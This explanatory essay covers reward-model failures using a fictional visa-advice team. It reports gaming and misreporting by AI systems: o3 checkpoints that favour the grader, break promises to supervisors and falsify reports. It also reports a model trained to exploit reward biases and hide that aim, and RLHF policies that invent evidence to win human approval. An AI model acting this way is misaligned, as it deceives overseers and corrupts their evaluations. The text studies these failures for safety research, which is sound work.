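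The agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that died or got stuck would have failed through lack of ability instead. The reward was correct throughout, since it was given only for coins. But in training, running right led to exactly as much reward as seeking the coin.

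A success rate can make the failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that chose at random among rightward moves and jumps. The difference could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

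More varied training levels fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect them anywhere.

The fictional team could run into the same problem with its prompts. Suppose every training prompt that calls for a warning about nationality contains the word "visa". The assistant might learn to add the warning whenever it sees that word, then leave it out of an answer about residence permits. The reward model might be able to score permit answers perfectly, but it won't be given any if no training prompt asks about permits. The team should look for coincidences in its prompts as well as faults in its reward model. A policy may also carry a habit beyond the prompts where it was rewarded, as happened when creature words spread beyond the "Nerdy" prompt.

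### Policies that aim at the grader's approval

A language model could learn the substitute goal of doing whatever its grader rewards, which is harder to detect than running to the right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI. They count a policy as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that guides behaviour, whether or not the model has anything like human conviction.

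In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A copy of OpenAI's o3 model saved late in training answered 4.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which is a kind of behaviour. A policy can learn a single trick for skipping difficult tests without representing a grader, and a reward-seeking policy can behave very well if its grader is good.

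Suppose two assistants train on the same 31,000 prompts. One gives the advice the team wants, and the other gives whatever advice it expects the reward model to score highly. If the reward model is right on every prompt, both give the same advice and earn the same reward, so training favours neither. If the reward model is wrong on 1% of the prompts, the second assistant can earn more on about 310 of them, and training favours it. Repairing the reward model removes this advantage but doesn't give a reward-seeking policy the intended aim.

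More varied prompts may not help either. Moving the coin worked because running right and collecting the coin then earned different rewards. But during training the grader's approval is the reward, so changing the prompts cannot separate the two.

#### Planting beliefs about the grader

To tell the two kinds of policy apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable, because a capable model may doubt the statement or recognize that it is being tested. In one trial, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and wrote the code the user would want.

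They used synthetic document finetuning instead. This method trains a model further on invented articles, memos and papers that all take some claim for granted. Planting one belief would have been ambiguous, though. A model that learns of its grader's taste in code may infer that users share it, and adopt that style for their sake. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party:

1. Choose two interchangeable coding styles, such as single and double quotation marks.
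2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double quotes.
3. Train a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use single quotes.

The documents described each party's preferences but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, so the model could not produce the effect by imitating the documents.

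In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, the researchers define the grader gap for a feature f as

rate of f (grader prefers f, user prefers the alternative) − rate of f (grader prefers the alternative, user prefers f)

If the first copy used single quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model followed the user over the grader. Other versions replaced the user with OpenAI's leadership, to represent the developer, or with a fictional European law, as a control.

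#### What changed during training

They tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, but they should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

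The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can't finish its work without the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
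| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the grader rewarded finishing the task: about twice as high for the early checkpoint and nearly 70 times as high for the late one. A second task, in which the model comes under pressure to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before the researchers planted any belief, so the documents didn't cause its dishonesty. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the checkpoint behaved honestly, which is how a reward-seeking policy can look well behaved. A developer who saw only the 9% rate would probably be pleased with the checkpoint.

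Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on the other three evaluations, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers think this copy had learned its role poorly, which is plausible but makes the check less convincing. The method did better on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

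The increase during training comes from a single run of one model family. The checkpoints had no safety training, so their rates of dishonesty don't describe the released o3. A small gap on another model would be hard to interpret, because the documents might not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour.

### A known reward and a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic describe a model whose aim went beyond what its reward covered. They invented 52 reward model biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. They trained a language model on documents that presented these biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The reinforcement learning reward neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting the other five.

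The trained model also exploited those five more often. It even exploited new biases that it had only read about in a news article in its prompt. A model that had learned only 47 habits would have done neither, so this one had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

A tester with full access to the reward could have found all 47 biases without being able to predict the other five. The model had learned about those five from documents it had trained on earlier. In a blind exercise, three teams with access to the model and its training data worked out its hidden aim by finding those documents. A fourth team, which could only query the model, failed to find it.

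Asking the policy about its aims may not help, because Marks and colleagues had also trained the model to conceal them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B and found that the behavior similarly spread to biases they had held out of training. Before concealment training, an automated questioner could get the model to admit what it was doing. Afterwards, the questioner almost never succeeded, even when the researchers told it what the model was hiding.

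The replication also found that the training method mattered, even when the same rule scored the answers. Direct preference optimization on pairs of high-reward and low-reward answers produced a model that exploited the held-out biases, while fine-tuning on only high-reward answers generalized less well. The scoring rule alone was therefore not enough to predict which tendency the model would learn.

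Both teams deliberately planted the beliefs and taught the concealment. Their results show that a policy can have an aim broader than its reward, but not how often ordinary training produces such an aim.

### Whether policies pursue reward

Researchers disagree about how much a reward reveals about a policy's aims. One view is that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the policy doesn't receive its score as an input, and after training it usually isn't scored at all. The policy ends up with whatever tendencies earned reward. The coin agent fits this view well, since it ran past coins even though every reward it had earned came from one.

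Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network to predict reward, and it often shares layers with the policy. Some planning systems choose actions by their predicted value, and a decision transformer takes the desired reward as an input. But a network can contain information about reward without choosing actions to get it. Højmark and colleagues, citing Alex Turner, also note that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all. They count a policy as reward-seeking only if its beliefs about the grader guide its actions.

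The opposing view is that the reward remains the best available evidence of what training encourages, whatever the policy's aims are. The covariance forecast supports this view because it successfully predicted how training would change a policy's answers. Højmark and colleagues also argue that a policy that tracks the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function, so more reinforcement learning should make reward-seeking more common.

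The two views are compatible on prompts like those used in training, where the reward predicts behaviour fairly well. They differ on unfamiliar prompts, where the o3 results are a problem for both. Some policies evidently represent their graders, which counts against a strong version of the first view. But a policy that adapts to its grader will behave differently when it infers a different one, and nobody can predict that behaviour by examining the original reward.

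The fictional team therefore needs to test the finished assistant on questions where the intended aim and its likely substitutes would lead to different answers. It could ask about residence permits, for example, or mention in a visa question that a reviewer will be marking the answer for confidence. If the assistant then drops its warning, the team has learned something it could not have learned by testing the reward model. However, the assistant may keep the warning only because it recognized the test.

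### Judges who can be persuaded

The problems so far can occur even when the reward is correct. A reward model can also be wrong and still pass its tests, because the people who labeled the test data make the same mistakes. Agreement with human judges measures correctness only if the judges can tell right answers from wrong ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separated three things developers tend to treat as one: whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and how the training reward scores it. They trained one policy to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each story answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge each program.

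Training raised human approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, while correctness barely improved. People also became worse at spotting errors. Training with a reward model built for the story task raised the share of wrong answers they approved from 41.0% to 65.1%. The policy had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories. The programming policy wrote partly incorrect code that still passed the simple tests its judges tended to write.

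Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned the cause of these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the original code cut each story to a small fraction of its length during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify one, so training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

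Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment for one of the two story rewards, with full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy improved little, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but perhaps not all of the reward hacking. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy, and they agree that optimizing for human feedback creates some incentive to mislead.

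So the original percentages are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. They still show that people who have the passage available can approve most of the wrong answers they see, if those answers are argued well enough.

The accuracy test could mislead the fictional team. If hurried labellers approve invented visa fees, a reward model that has learned to reward those fees will match the labellers' choices on new pairs and score highly. Adding labellers helps with careless mistakes but not with an argument that persuades them all. The team can measure the problem by slipping answers with known errors into the labelling queue and counting how many the labellers approve. It should also check that the reward model's input includes everything needed to judge an answer.

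### Preference data shaped by the policy

The policy can influence its own reward model, because developers often collect preference pairs from the policy's answers. This is normally good practice. But the labels don't record why one answer is better, so if the policy's better answers share an irrelevant feature, the reward model may learn to prefer that feature.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a policy that tended to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. Only the best answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the worst did in 0.12%. Human labellers produced a similar imbalance, although nobody had asked for answers about AI.

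A reward model trained on these pairs preferred the version with the keyword in 76.9% of 1,000 new pairs with otherwise similar content. Reinforcement learning against it raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%. Testing the reward model on matched pairs for the keyword would have revealed this fault before policy training.

Matched pairs would have given false reassurance in the next experiment. Hahm and colleagues took four outside reward models that had not been trained on this policy's data. On the matched pairs, all four scored the versions without the keyword higher. Yet when the researchers used them for best-of-n sampling, the keyword became more common as n increased.

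The reason is that the keyword appeared in the policy's good answers and not in its poor ones. Suppose good answers score 2 points higher than poor ones, and the keyword lowers an answer's score by 0.2 points. A matched pair shows the 0.2-point penalty, but among the policy's own answers, those with the keyword still score 1.8 points higher than those without it. If half the answers contain the keyword, its covariance with the score is 0.45, which correctly predicts that the keyword will spread. The team should therefore calculate the covariance on its own assistant's answers, even for features where the reward model has passed the matched-pair test.

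By the fifth round of relabelling, the keyword spread much more slowly, but quality also improved much more slowly. When the researchers built a policy whose answers were about equally good with and without the keyword, the keyword did not spread. This suggests a more direct fix, which is to break the link between the keyword and answer quality. If the fictional assistant's most accurate visa answers all recommend the same agency, the team can add accurate answers that don't mention the agency to both the assistant's fine-tuning data and the preference pairs.

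Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and the keyword themselves, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. When they tested a weaker link, with only a slight difference in quality, best-of-16 sampling still raised the share of answers with the keyword from 11.0% to 33.2%.
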